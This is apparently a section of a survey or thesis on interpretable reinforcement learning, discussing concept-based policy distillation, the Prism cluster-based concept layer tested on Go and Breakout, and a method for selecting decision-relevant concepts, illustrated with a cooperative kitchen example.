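Some methods start from a trained policy and produce a concept-based one. In policy distillation, a new network, the student, learns to imitate the trained one, the teacher. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, apply the idea to concept-based policies. A simple training objective for such a student would be

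$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid h)\,\big\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid \hat c(h))\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat c_j).$$

The first term measures how far the student's action probabilities $\pi_S$ are from the teacher's, $\pi_T$, given the history $h$. The second is the usual concept loss.

Students can also be decision trees. VIPER, described in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), extracts a tree from a neural policy and its action values, and MAVIPER extends this to several agents. A tree whose inputs were concepts would come closer to Rudin's ideal than a bottleneck made of two networks. Poupart and colleagues object that distillation takes a lot of computation and that it is hard to capture complex policies as a whole this way.

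Whether imperfect imitation matters depends on which policy will be used. If the student replaces the teacher, its explanation describes its own decisions, and disagreements with the teacher affect only how well it plays. If the student is used to explain the teacher, Rudin's objection applies in full. A student that agrees with its teacher at 99% of time steps will disagree at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes, if the disagreements are independent. In a team, one different action can change what the partner does next, so the two policies may soon be in different situations.

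### Adding a concept layer to a trained agent

*Prism* keeps a trained agent's encoder (the first layers, which process the board) and replaces the rest. It sorts the encoder's activations into 64 clusters, which are its "concepts" and need no labels. It then trains a new policy that receives only the current position's cluster number.

In Go on a 7×7 board, this did not measurably hurt play. The strongest agent won 98.5% of its games against a standard program before the change and 99.1% after it. However, another agent's encoder put every position it met into the same cluster, so its concept layer gave the new policy no information about the board, and that policy still won 98% of its games. A high win rate against this opponent is therefore very weak evidence that the clusters capture strategy.

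*Prism* also reports that replacing the cluster number with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests. The new policy has no other input, so this figure mainly reflects how often it chooses different moves for different clusters. The clusters depend on the random start of the sorting procedure. Repeated runs scored 0.214 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

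In Breakout, a video game about hitting a ball with a paddle, the same method reduced reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, which is what a random player gets. The right move depends on where the ball is heading, which the clusters didn't preserve. A cook could have the same difficulty telling whether its partner is walking towards it or away from it.

### Choosing concepts that affect decisions

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) starts with a large bank of named yes-or-no concepts, rather than discovering unnamed clusters, and chooses a small set for the policy to use. A concept is worth including if leaving it out would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions.

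To measure this, they use the action values of a trained policy, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

Suppose two kitchen states differ only in whether the partner holds a dish. If the partner has one, fetching a dish is worth 12 and fetching an onion is worth 20. If not, the values are 18 and 15. The distance between the states is 6, and the best action differs. If no selected concept distinguishes the two states, the policy has to treat them alike. The algorithm looks for a set of $k$ concepts that keeps the total distance between states the concepts don't distinguish small, while separating most pairs where the trained policy acts differently.

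The largest distance between any two confused states, $\epsilon$, also limits how much value the agent can lose compared with the best policy:

$$V^{*}(s) - V_{\text{concepts}}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, which is far too loose to be useful. Raman and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the set with the smallest $\epsilon$, but the version they tested relaxes one of the proof's conditions. The experiments are therefore more informative than the guarantee.

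They tested five single-agent environments, using a quarter of the available concepts and assuming the agent received their true values. The algorithm beat random selection and two simple selection rules in four of the five, by 5% to 159%. In a separate test with imperfect estimates, they corrected the estimates for a random half of the selected concepts. In a grid-world task, reward was then 87% higher than with the best alternative selection, but in a boxing game it was only 0.5% higher.

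This method could also help with regression, because it gives a reason to probe for some concepts before others. In a team, though, the action values depend on the partner. Whether the partner holds a dish may matter a lot if that partner delivers soup promptly, but hardly at all if it tends to carry the dish elsewhere. A concept list chosen with one partner could therefore leave out concepts that the cook needs with another.
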